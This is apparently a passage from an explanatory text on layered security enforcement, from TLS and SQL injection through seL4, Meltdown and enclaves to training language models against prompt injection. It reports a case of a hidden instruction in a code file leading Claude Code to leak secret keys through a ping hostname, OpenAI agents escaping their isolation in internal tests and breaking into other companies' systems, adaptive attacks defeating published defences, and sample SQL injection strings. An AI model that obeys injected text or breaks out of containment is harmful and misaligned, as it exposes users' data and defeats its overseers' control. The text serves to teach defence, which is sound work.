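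Cryptography provides such a secret. To sign a message, the sender combines it with a private key, a large number that nobody else has, to compute a signature. The receiver checks the signature with a matching public key, which anyone can know. If an attacker changes one character of the message, the check fails, and the attacker cannot compute a new signature without the private key. Lampson's program numbers did not need to be secret because the system attached them, but here no shared system exists to attach the sender's identity, so the private key must be secret.

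TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, uses signatures to start a connection. In the usual case:

1. The server sends a certificate, in which an organisation that the browser trusts has signed a statement linking the server's name to its public key.
2. The server signs data from the current connection, which shows that it has the matching private key. An attacker cannot reuse an old signature, because the data is different each time.
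3. The browser and server agree on new secret keys for this connection.
4. Each side adds a code to every later message, computed from a secret key, the message and its position in the sequence. If someone on the route alters, repeats or inserts a message, the code is wrong and the receiver closes the connection.

CISA recommends using the latest version of TLS and authenticating the protocols that routers use to exchange routes. These checks depend on the endpoints keeping their keys secret. An attacker who takes over the server can send messages with valid codes.

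They also depend on mathematical problems being too hard for an attacker to solve. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms based on different mathematics.

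### SQL injection

Authentication establishes who sent a message, but a legitimate sender can still mix its own commands with a stranger's text. Websites often do this when they query a database. The website logs in with its own password, then sends queries, written in a language called SQL, that include whatever a visitor typed.

Suppose that a company's staff directory lets visitors look up a telephone extension by surname. The programmer writes the start of the query, adds the visitor's text, and finishes with a quotation mark. For a visitor who types Smith, the database receives:

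`SELECT extension FROM staff WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The database first parses this text, which means working out its structure. The quotation marks show where the surname begins and ends. The structure is a single condition, that the surname equals a certain value, so the database returns the extension of everyone called Smith.

If an innocent visitor types O'Hara, the query ends with `surname = 'O'Hara'`. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname, cannot make sense of the remaining letters, and returns an error. The visitor has changed the structure of the query by accident. Another visitor might do so deliberately by typing `Smith' OR 'a' = 'a`, which produces:

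`SELECT extension FROM staff WHERE surname = 'Smith' OR 'a' = 'a'`

The query now has two conditions joined by OR, and the second is always true, so the database returns every extension in the directory. This attack is called SQL injection. It does little harm here, but on a more sensitive database the same mistake can let an attacker read or change everything the website's account can reach.

### Prepared statements

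A prepared statement keeps the visitor's text out of the parser. The programmer writes a query with a placeholder:

`SELECT extension FROM staff WHERE surname = ?`

1. The website sends this text to the database without the visitor's input.
2. The database parses it. The structure is one condition, that the surname must equal a value to be supplied later.
3. The website sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the placeholder.
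4. The database compares that value with each surname in the table.

If the visitor types O'Hara, the database finds O'Hara's extension. If the visitor types `Smith' OR 'a' = 'a`, the database looks for a person whose surname is that entire string and finds nobody. OR has no special effect because the database parses the query before the value arrives and never parses the value.

The guarantee therefore covers every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of. The structure of the command depends only on the query with its placeholder, so nobody has to check the visitor's text for dangerous characters. The no-execute bit similarly prevents the processor from running a data page, whatever it contains.

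Escaping is an older defence that tries to make the visitor's text safe before adding it to the query. In standard SQL, two apostrophes inside a quoted value represent one, so an escaping function changes O'Hara to O''Hara. The database then finds the right person. But the parser still reads the visitor's text, so the defence works only if the escaping function and the parser agree about every possible input. They can disagree in several ways:

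- **Missing quotation marks.** If the query looks up a staff number, as in `WHERE id = 7`, the value may have no quotation marks around it. A visitor who types `7 OR 1 = 1` adds a condition without using an apostrophe, so the function has nothing to escape.
- **Different character sets.** Some functions put a backslash before each apostrophe. In certain Chinese character sets, the database can read the preceding byte and the backslash as a single character, which leaves the apostrophe unescaped.
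- **Omissions.** The programmer has to escape every value in every query, and one forgotten value is enough for an attack.

A programmer can avoid each of these mistakes, and correct escaping stops injection. But it depends on the details of the escaping function, the parser and their settings, so a change to any of them can create a vulnerability.

Prepared statements have limits too. A placeholder can stand for a value but usually not for the name of a table or column, so a website that lets visitors choose how to sort a list should select the column name from a fixed set. If the programmer adds a visitor's text to the query before preparing it, the parser reads that text as part of the query and the guarantee is lost. Some programming libraries imitate prepared statements by escaping the values and sending one combined string, so they have the same weaknesses as escaping.

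The guarantee covers only the structure of the query. Deciding whether Bob may see O'Hara's extension requires a separate permission check. The guarantee also does not protect other programs that later read the data. If a visitor stores a script in the database and the website inserts it into a page without precautions, another visitor's browser may run it.

### Why prompt injection lacks this remedy

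Prompt injection resembles SQL injection because both exploit applications that combine their own instructions with untrusted text. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argued that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, and prepared statements enforce that difference. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

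The model has no equivalent of the step in which the database fixes the structure of the command before the data arrives. Developers can put marks around untrusted text or train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions. David C accepts that such methods can make attacks harder, but says developers who use them are trying to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

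The database only has to compare O'Hara with other surnames, so it can ignore what the text means, whereas a model that assesses a job application has to let the meaning of the CV affect its answer. Even a perfect label for the candidate's words would not determine how much influence they should have.

Writing about current models, David C says there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and recommends using ordinary software to limit what it can do. By his account, SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without adequate protection, and it took a decade of breaches to make safer methods standard. He fears that companies adding language models to their products will repeat this history, and advises against using a model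 where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

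## Why enforcement from a lower layer works, and how it fails

Page permissions, user IDs and prepared statements can all stop attacks that their designers never thought of, and for much the same reasons. Suppose that a company wants to keep Bob's word processor out of the payroll file. It could choose a word processor whose programmers promise that it never opens other people's files, or it could rely on the kernel to refuse. The case for relying on the kernel has four steps:

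1. The word processor cannot read the disk itself, so it has to ask the kernel to open a file. If the kernel refuses, the file stays closed, and nobody has to notice a breach or repair the damage.
2. The kernel consults Bob's user ID and the file's permissions, which it keeps where the word processor cannot write.
3. The decision depends on who is asking and for what. The text of Bob's documents plays no part in it, so no wording can change the result.
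4. The code that makes the decision can be far smaller than the programs it restricts, so people have some chance of checking all of it.

A restriction inside the word processor has none of these advantages. It depends on the whole program working correctly, whatever document it opens. Suppose a stranger sends Bob a document that exploits a bug and takes over the program. The stranger can then skip the restriction, because it is part of the code he now controls, but he still cannot skip the kernel's check.

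Jordan (1981), in an article for Honeywell, explained that Multics stored each file's access list with the file's location, much as a page table stores permissions with addresses. But Jordan warned that such a defence can fail if the hardware misbehaves, the operating system misuses its tables, or a mistake elsewhere lets a program bypass them. The guarantee therefore covers any program an attacker could write, but only while the lower layer works as intended.

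### Noninterference

To prove that a system keeps secrets, its designers first need to define exactly what that means. The Bell–LaPadula rules are not enough because they leave covert channels open. Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) proposed a stronger requirement called noninterference, under which nothing high-level users do can change what low-level users observe.

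For a system that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, let *l* be everything the low-level users put in, *h* everything the high-level users put in, and *O*(*l*, *h*) the outputs that the low-level users receive. The system satisfies noninterference if

*O*(*l*, *h*) = *O*(*l*, *h*′) for every *l*, *h* and *h*′.

Suppose a computer has 100 pages of memory, Alice's payroll program is high-level, and Bob's program is low-level. Bob's program uses 20 pages and asks how many are free. If Alice's program uses 30, the answer is 50, and if it uses 60, the answer is 20. Bob's input is the same in both cases but the output differs, so the system violates noninterference, even though Bob has not opened any of Alice's files.

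The system could instead give each program a fixed allowance of 50 pages and report only how many of those pages remain. Bob's program then gets the answer 30 whatever Alice's program does, but Bob cannot use Alice's spare pages.

The same equation can express integrity if *h* stands for untrusted inputs and *O* for trusted outputs. Few useful systems satisfy either version completely, because most need to declassify or endorse some data. Designers therefore name these exceptions and try to prove that the system allows no others.

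### What the seL4 proofs establish

The microkernel seL4 is the best evidence that a lower layer can be small enough to verify. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a chain of mathematical proofs, which a computer has checked:

- The machine code does what the C code describes.
- The C code does exactly what the kernel's specification describes, and nothing more.
- A kernel that follows the specification prevents a program from changing data, learning information or interfering with other programs' resources without authorisation.

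Together, these results show that the security properties hold for the code that actually runs, although some processors and configurations have only some of the results. The confidentiality result is a form of noninterference between groups of programs. The first result also removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, which makes that base much smaller. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the compiler at hundreds of thousands of lines and the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000.

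The original 2009 proof of seL4 took 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, to cover 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years and says the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. He also says the effort increases with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. A similar proof for all of Linux is therefore impractical with the methods used for seL4.

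The proofs rest on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, and 1,200 lines of start-up code, are correct.
- The processor and memory work as the mathematical model of them describes, and the kernel manages the caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
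- The model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The Foundation acknowledges that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof covers information that programs might pass through data stored in the kernel, but not through timing. Heiser adds that the proofs currently apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. The proofs also do not guarantee that somebody has set the system up sensibly. If an administrator gives Bob's program a capability for the payroll file, seL4 will correctly let the program use it.

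According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Developers have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out, including start-up code. For example, the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a possible crash in cache maintenance. The next major release fixed further problems, some of which Anthropic had reported. According to the Foundation's release announcement, *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, these problems were in unverified configurations or in code outside the proofs' scope.

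This pattern is what we would expect if the proofs work. Careful programming probably explains part of it, since the Foundation says even seL4's unverified configurations have fewer defects than normal software. But those configurations have had some defects, while the verified code has had none. Heiser also mentions a 2021 hacking conference where nobody managed to compromise a drone protected by seL4. That is weaker evidence because, as Anderson's panel said of tiger teams, a failed attack does not show that no attack exists.

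### The semantic gap

A kernel that works correctly will still send a harmful email, because its rules refer to processes, files and network connections rather than to the content of messages. A friendly reminder and a request for a fraudulent payment can leave through the same connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several universities and companies, calls this problem the semantic gap. People express a policy in terms of meaning or purpose, but the layer that enforces it works with something more basic.

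Each layer can enforce rules only about the things it handles:

| Layer | What its rules can refer to | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | memory pages, privilege levels | This program may not write to that page. |
| Kernel | processes, files, connections | The mail program may not open the payroll file. |
| Mail server | senders, recipients, attachments | Bob may write only to colleagues. |

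The mail server's rule is closer to what the company cares about, but it applies only to messages that go through the mail server. If Bob's program can connect directly to an outside server, it can avoid the rule. The company can combine the layers by having the kernel, the lower layer, block every connection except the one to the company's mail server. Any message the program sends out must then pass the mail server's check.

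Language-model agents widen the gap because they turn a broad request directly into low-level actions such as shell commands. The position paper gives an example involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code needed its user's approval to run many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not to run ping, which tests whether another machine responds. An attacker hid an instruction in a code file that led the agent to read secret keys and include them in the name of the machine to test. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server. The agent didn't need approval because the rule depended on which command it ran, not on the machine name it supplied.

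A developer could use another language model to judge whether each action is harmful. That model can consider what an action means, but the text it evaluates can influence its judgment, which undermines much of the argument for lower-layer enforcement. According to the position paper, nobody can prove such a checker correct without an exact statement of which actions it should allow.

Because of the semantic gap, enforcement from a lower layer cannot make a program behave well, but it can limit the harm the program does. If the mail server delivers only to Bob's colleagues and the kernel blocks other routes, a deceived agent may still send them a foolish message, but it cannot send his files to a stranger.

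### Leaks through shared resources

Programs that share a machine can affect each other in ways the rules leave out, even when the rules cover everything a program is supposed to do. Lampson described this in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program could encode the data in the bill it sends for its services. It could also signal the data by alternating between heavy calculation and waiting for the disk, while another program measures how fast the machine is running.

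In Lampson's example, the program leaks data deliberately, through a covert channel. A program can also leak data by accident, through a side channel. For instance, the time an encryption program takes may depend on its secret key, and an attacker who measures that time can learn something about the key.

Designers can reduce these leaks by giving programs separate resources, clearing shared ones between uses, or making clocks less precise. Whether a slower leak is acceptable depends on the secret. At one bit per minute, leaking a gigabyte of payroll records would take about 15,000 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four hours.

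seL4 already removes one channel by making each program supply the memory the kernel needs to serve it, so programs do not compete for a common pool. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes work on extending the proofs to time protection, which aims to stop one program from affecting the timing of another.

A leak of this kind exposes secret data but does not itself let a program change data or use a right it lacks. If the secret is a password, however, an attacker can use it to do further damage.

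### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, used timing leaks to get around the processor's own protections. Both exploit the way a fast processor starts later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, then discards the results if the later instructions should not have run. Xiong and Szefer (2021), in *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks and Their Mitigations*, identify two components in all such attacks: instructions whose results the processor later discards, and a covert channel that gets the information out.

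In the Meltdown attack, a program tries to read the kernel's memory. The page permissions forbid this, and the processor eventually raises a fault. But *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that on affected processors, later instructions can use the forbidden value before the fault takes effect. The processor then discards the value but leaves traces of its use in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The program can work out the value by timing its own memory accesses.

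The kernel usually maps all of the machine's physical memory, so an attacker who could read the kernel's memory could read everyone's. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that such an attacker could also read the memory of other customers' virtual machines in the cloud. The fault lay in the hardware, so even a kernel without bugs was vulnerable.

Spectre exploits a program that has permission to read the secret. Suppose the kernel checks whether a number supplied by Bob's program is within the length of a table, then reads that entry. Before the check finishes, the processor may predict that it will succeed and read beyond the end of the table. The read breaks no page permission, because the kernel is allowed to read that memory. This is a form of confused deputy. The processor discards the result when the check fails, but the read leaves a trace in the cache.

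The main software fix for Meltdown removed almost all kernel memory from the page tables that a program uses. The forbidden address then has no translation, so the processor has nothing to read before the fault. Lipp and colleagues point out that researchers had designed this separation earlier to hide the kernel's location in memory.

Spectre is harder to fix because processors rely on guessing for their speed. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) found that stopping the processor from working ahead at vulnerable points greatly slowed it. Separating programs also helps, which is one reason Chrome gives each website its own process.

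The cost of the fixes varies greatly with the work the computer is doing:

- Simakov, Innus and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications*, tested scientific programs before and after the first patches. Programs on one machine ran 2–3% slower, and programs spread over several machines 5–11% slower. Some individual functions lost as much as 74% of their speed.
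- Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found that changes to newer processors had cut the cost tenfold for work that uses the operating system heavily. The cost for JavaScript had hardly changed.
- *Comprehensive Kernel Safety in the Spectre Era* (2024) tested a proposal for more thorough protection of the kernel. It slowed some programs by less than 5%, but made the most demanding operating system tests take 3 to 10 times as long.

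These attacks disproved the assumption that data stays secret when a processor denies access to it. They gave an attacker no way to make the processor grant access, and engineers fixed Meltdown by changing the layers below the attacker's program.

### Rowhammer and hardware enclaves

Rowhammer undermines a different assumption, that memory keeps what the processor stored there. Memory chips hold bits as small electric charges in closely packed rows. If a program accesses one row often enough in a short time, it can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and change bits it has no permission to write. The program has permission for every access it makes, so the permission check doesn't block any of them. Refreshing the charges more often makes such changes rarer but uses time and power, and error-correcting memory costs more. Heiser says that if hardware misbehaves like this, "all bets are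 off", even for seL4.

Some processors offer enclaves, areas of memory that the processor encrypts and protects from the kernel and the hypervisor. Enclaves let a customer run a program on a cloud company's machine without trusting the company's software. The processor also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program in the enclave.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves in Intel and AMD processors. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted form, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including some that sign attestations. With an attestation key, an attacker can forge a statement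 that a program is running in a genuine enclave.

The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to resist. Enclaves may still protect a customer from other customers or from an outsider who has broken into the cloud company's software. They are a poor defence against the company itself, because its staff can open the machine.

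Flaws can also lie in the code that hardware relies on. A root of trust is the part of a chip that checks other software before allowing it to run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models found a flaw in a root of trust called Caliptra. Caliptra's update process could have let it run unverified firmware.

### Kernel flaws found with AI

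An attacker seldom needs a hardware flaw, because ordinary kernels have plenty of software bugs. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the latest Linux kernel, which has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the model found 948 separate flaws through which an ordinary user could become root. The model's agents demonstrated them on machines with the usual protections on, at an average cost of about $1,280 each. They examined only about 7% of the code, the security-relevant parts that ordinary users can reach.

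After ten days, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the main kernel and another 43 had fixes on the way, together 11% of the total. OpenAI was still sending reports to the developers. It warned that on a system without the latest fixes, people should treat an ordinary account as equivalent to root access for a well-resourced attacker. If Bob had those resources, the permissions on the payroll file would not stop him on such a system.

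The number of known flaws was already rising before this search. Linux releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 catalogued flaws each, while release 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, according to figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux. The figures appear in a Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). They count repairs and don't measure how dangerous Linux is. TechSpot (2026) adds that most catalogued flaws are minor or affect obsolete parts of the kernel, and that the developers have deleted some old drivers that contained dozens of flaws.

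AI also helps fix flaws. OpenAI's system wrote a patch for each one it found. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) reports that in one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber new AI bug reports. Torvalds thought most other parts had not yet reached that point.

In a 2026 incident described in the position paper on agent security, OpenAI's agents used a shared service to get around their isolation during internal tests, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the paper, such failures come from particular gaps, such as a route that the checks do not cover, and do not show that containment is impossible. Some researchers conclude instead that a sufficiently capable AI agent will always find a way out of the software that confines it.

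That reply is sound, but it leaves open whether engineers can find and close every gap in a system of realistic size. They have come close with seL4, which has 10,000 lines of code, but the October search shows that they are far from doing so with Linux. A single mistake in the checks or the code around them can be enough to break enforcement.

A practical response is to depend on less code. OpenAI recommends additional barriers such as Firecracker, which runs programs in small virtual machines, and gVisor, which puts a second kernel between a program and Linux. An attacker who takes over the first layer then needs another flaw to get through the second. This helps less if the layers share a weakness, as they may when both depend on the same processor. Reducing the exposed code also does not prevent every attack. A smaller search of a hardened Linux kernel with fewer exposed functions still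 produced 21 working attacks.

But when developers add a missing check, the repair can last, because an attacker cannot get past it by rephrasing the request. Similarly, according to the position paper, removing a permission from a policy never allows a previously forbidden action if the enforcement works correctly, so an administrator can tighten the rules without retesting every possible attack.

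## Trust levels taught to a language model by training

Suppose Bob's company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model, and Bob asks it to summarise a letter from a supplier. The assistant's software joins three pieces of text into one sequence of tokens in the model's context window: the company's system prompt, Bob's request, and the supplier's letter. Developers try to preserve the difference in authority between these pieces by marking each one and training the model to treat them differently based on the marks.

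### Role markers

The software prepares the model's input in three steps:

1. It puts the pieces in order and adds a marker before each one that gives its role, such as system, user or tool.
2. It runs a tokenizer, which converts the result into a list of numbers, one for each token. A common word might become 4,812 and the system marker 200,006.
3. It passes the list to the model, which replaces each number with a vector (a longer list of numbers that represents the token) and computes the next token from all of them.

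The markers are reserved tokens, and ordinary text is never encoded with their numbers. If the supplier's letter contains the characters programmers use to write the system marker, a correctly written application encodes them as ordinary letters and punctuation, so the supplier cannot forge the marker. Similarly, a program in Lampson's message system cannot change the sender's number.

In Lampson's system, however, the recipient can be a short program that compares the number with a list. A language model instead receives the marker as one more token in its input, and the marker's effect on the output depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An application can guarantee that a marker is genuine, but whether the model acts on it depends on what the model learned in training.

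Models pick up some of this behaviour without deliberate training. As *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains, much training text now consists of conversations with role markers, in which the assistant nearly always obeys what follows a system marker. Developers then train the behaviour deliberately, and the better this training works, the more harm a wrong label can do, because the model gives more influence to any text under a privileged marker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac application that let an untrusted document add text to its saved "memories", which should hold only the user's own preferences. Training a model to respect its user's preferences would make such a flaw more harmful.

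### What attention computes

A language model combines information from different tokens through a calculation called attention. It computes a query vector *q*ᵢ for the token it is working on and a key vector *k*ⱼ for each token it might draw on, both of length *d*. The attention logit

*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

measures how relevant token *j* is to token *i*. The model takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Token *i* then receives a weighted average of the information from the other tokens.

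Suppose *d* is 4 and there are only two tokens, one from the system prompt and one from the supplier's letter. If the products *q* · *k* are 4 and 6, the logits are 2 and 3, and the weights are 27% and 73%. The letter has almost three times as much influence on this step as the system prompt. The formula has no term for where a token came from, so it cannot reduce the letter's weight because of its source.

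The source can still have an indirect effect. Attention in one layer can copy information from a role marker into the vectors of the tokens that follow it, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from those vectors. Training determines how strong this effect is and in which texts it occurs.

The one hard rule in attention is that a token in a text-generating model cannot draw on later tokens, because the calculation sets their weights to exactly zero. The rule depends only on position, although some researchers have proposed adding a term for source.

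### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode. It ranked the parts of the context window from highest to lowest as system messages, user messages, the model's own outputs, and the results of tools such as web searches.

The model should not ignore everything of low rank. If a car dealer's system prompt sets up a sales assistant and a customer asks it to answer in Spanish, it should do so, because the request fits the dealer's instructions. When a request conflicts with higher-ranked instructions, the model should ignore it if possible and otherwise refuse. Wallace and colleagues made training examples of both kinds:

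- **Context synthesis**, for instructions that fit. A language model writes a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts. The researchers place the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and train the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message.
- **Context ignorance**, for instructions that conflict. The researchers train the model to give the answer it would have given if the lower-ranked instruction had not been there.

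The second method has a precise target. Let *x* be the legitimate part of the input, *a* an injected instruction, and *y* the model's answer to *x* alone. Training raises the probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) over many examples. Complete success would mean that

*p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) for every *y* and every *a*.

This is the noninterference condition, with the injected instruction as the untrusted input. seL4's proofs cover every input that meets their assumptions, whereas training uses a sample of injected instructions and relies on the model to generalise to the rest.

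To get varied examples of injections in web pages, the researchers trained a second model to write them and rewarded it for misleading the first. They treated every instruction in a web page as one to ignore, a simpler rule than the hierarchy itself. They also left some kinds of attack out of the training data to test whether the model would generalise to them.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples. Its resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63% compared with a similar model without this training. Resistance to the kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser, improved by up to 34%. Training worked much better than a system message that explained the ranking. The trained model did worse on two tests of harmless requests, one with questions about the system message and one with requests that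 resembled attacks. The researchers expected more data to solve this, but warned that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### StruQ and SecAlign

Wallace and colleagues contrast their method with StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2024. StruQ has two levels, the prompt and the data, and trains the model to ignore every instruction in the data. This approach suits a task such as summarising a letter, where nothing in the letter should change the task.

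StruQ uses ordinary software to block forged markers and training to shape the model's behaviour. A front end puts the prompt and the data under reserved markers and removes anything in the data that imitates one. The developers then train the model on examples where the data contains an extra instruction and the correct response follows only the prompt.

SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, also shows the model what to avoid. Each training example has an input *x* with an injected instruction, a good response *y*⁺ that follows the prompt, and a bad response *y*⁻ that follows the injection. Let *r*(*y*) be the amount by which training has changed the logarithm of the probability of *y*. Training reduces the loss

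−log σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)]),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) and β is a positive constant. At the start nothing has changed, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the bracket grows to 30, the loss falls to about 0.05.

The loss approaches zero but never reaches it. The same is true of the probability of the bad response, because the model's output formula gives every token a probability above zero. A developer can discard unlikely tokens when generating text, but another input may make the bad response likely again.

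### Finer rankings

Real applications have more than two or three sources of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no earlier published method trained more than four levels, and presents one that trains five. The method adapts the kind of loss that SecAlign uses so that it also reflects how serious a violation is. A tool's output that overrides the platform's safety rules is more serious than a conflict further down the ranking.

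The paper compares its hierarchy to a lattice and the rule about tool outputs to Biba's "no write up". The comparison describes the intended result well, but the enforcement is different. A kernel that enforces Biba's model blocks every forbidden write, while a larger penalty during training makes the corresponding mistake less common.

OpenAI sets out the ranking it wants in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The 2025 versions put OpenAI's own fixed rules first, followed by system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and defaults that developers or users could change. Quoted text and tool output had no authority of their own. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's firm boundaries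 still limit everything else. Within those boundaries, and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value, and their instructions are usually the clearest sign of what that is.

This gives the model more room for judgment when its instructions don't cover a situation. If the supplier's letter asks for a reply by Friday, a useful assistant will tell Bob about the deadline, and may draft a reply if he has asked for help with his correspondence. An access matrix cannot express that rule, because the right response depends on what Bob would want.

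### A test of separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called SEP, which measures how well a model separates instructions from data. Each item adds a short extra task, called the probe, and a program can easily check whether the model completed it. For example, the main task might be to summarise a letter about shipping, and the probe might be to name the colour of a ripe banana. If the output contains "yellow", the model has almost certainly answered the probe.

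The tester runs each item twice, once with the probe among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with the probe in the data, where it should not. The score is

(items answered in the instructions but not in the data) / (items answered in the instructions).

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and leaves 60 of those 80 unanswered when they are in the data. Its separation score is 60/80 = 75%. The score excludes the other 20 probes so that a model gets no credit for leaving unanswered what it could not answer in either place. The test reports the 80% separately as a measure of usefulness, because a model that answers very few probes could still get a high separation score.

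SEP's probes are harmless and contain no persuasive language. A low score therefore shows that a model confuses instructions with data even without any attempt to deceive it, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the specific defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers behind the 2025 paper came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. One of the main contributors, Sitawarin, had also helped design StruQ.

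Some of the defences aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. The others aim to stop prompt injection. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an input, scored the model's response and used the score to choose the next input. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
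|---|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for each |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 96% and 98% with two methods |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the input | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design |
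| | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

Testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. The standard attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, an open model trained with a version of SecAlign. When Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks against this particular model, the success rate was 96%.

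The StruQ result supports the distinction between forging a marker and getting a model to ignore one. The successful attack that Nasr and colleagues print is ordinary text with no reserved tokens, so the model would have followed the wrong instruction even if a front end had filtered out every imitation marker.

The researchers compared human participants with the automated search on a subset of scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

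These rates are for an attacker with plenty of computing power, who in some tests also received a detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken but did not measure the effort required, and they warn against comparing the rates with one another. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The results also do not rule out better training. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier research on image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed, but training that generated new attacks against the current model at each stage gave meaningful protection. It protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

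### Recent attack success rates

OpenAI has since used a similar approach on a large scale. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models, so that the company can fix them before wide release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had reached the top of the usual robustness tests.

In August 2026, direct attacks written by GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In a direct attack, a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for the next model, against which direct attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time and indirect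 attacks 2.87%.

One likely reason for the gap is that an agent can refuse a user's improper request, but to do its job it has to use what its tools return, such as a web page. The direct figures may also overstate the models' resistance to attack, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to improve its models and to test them. A different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The following figures come from several different tests, so only rows with the same test are comparable:

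| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
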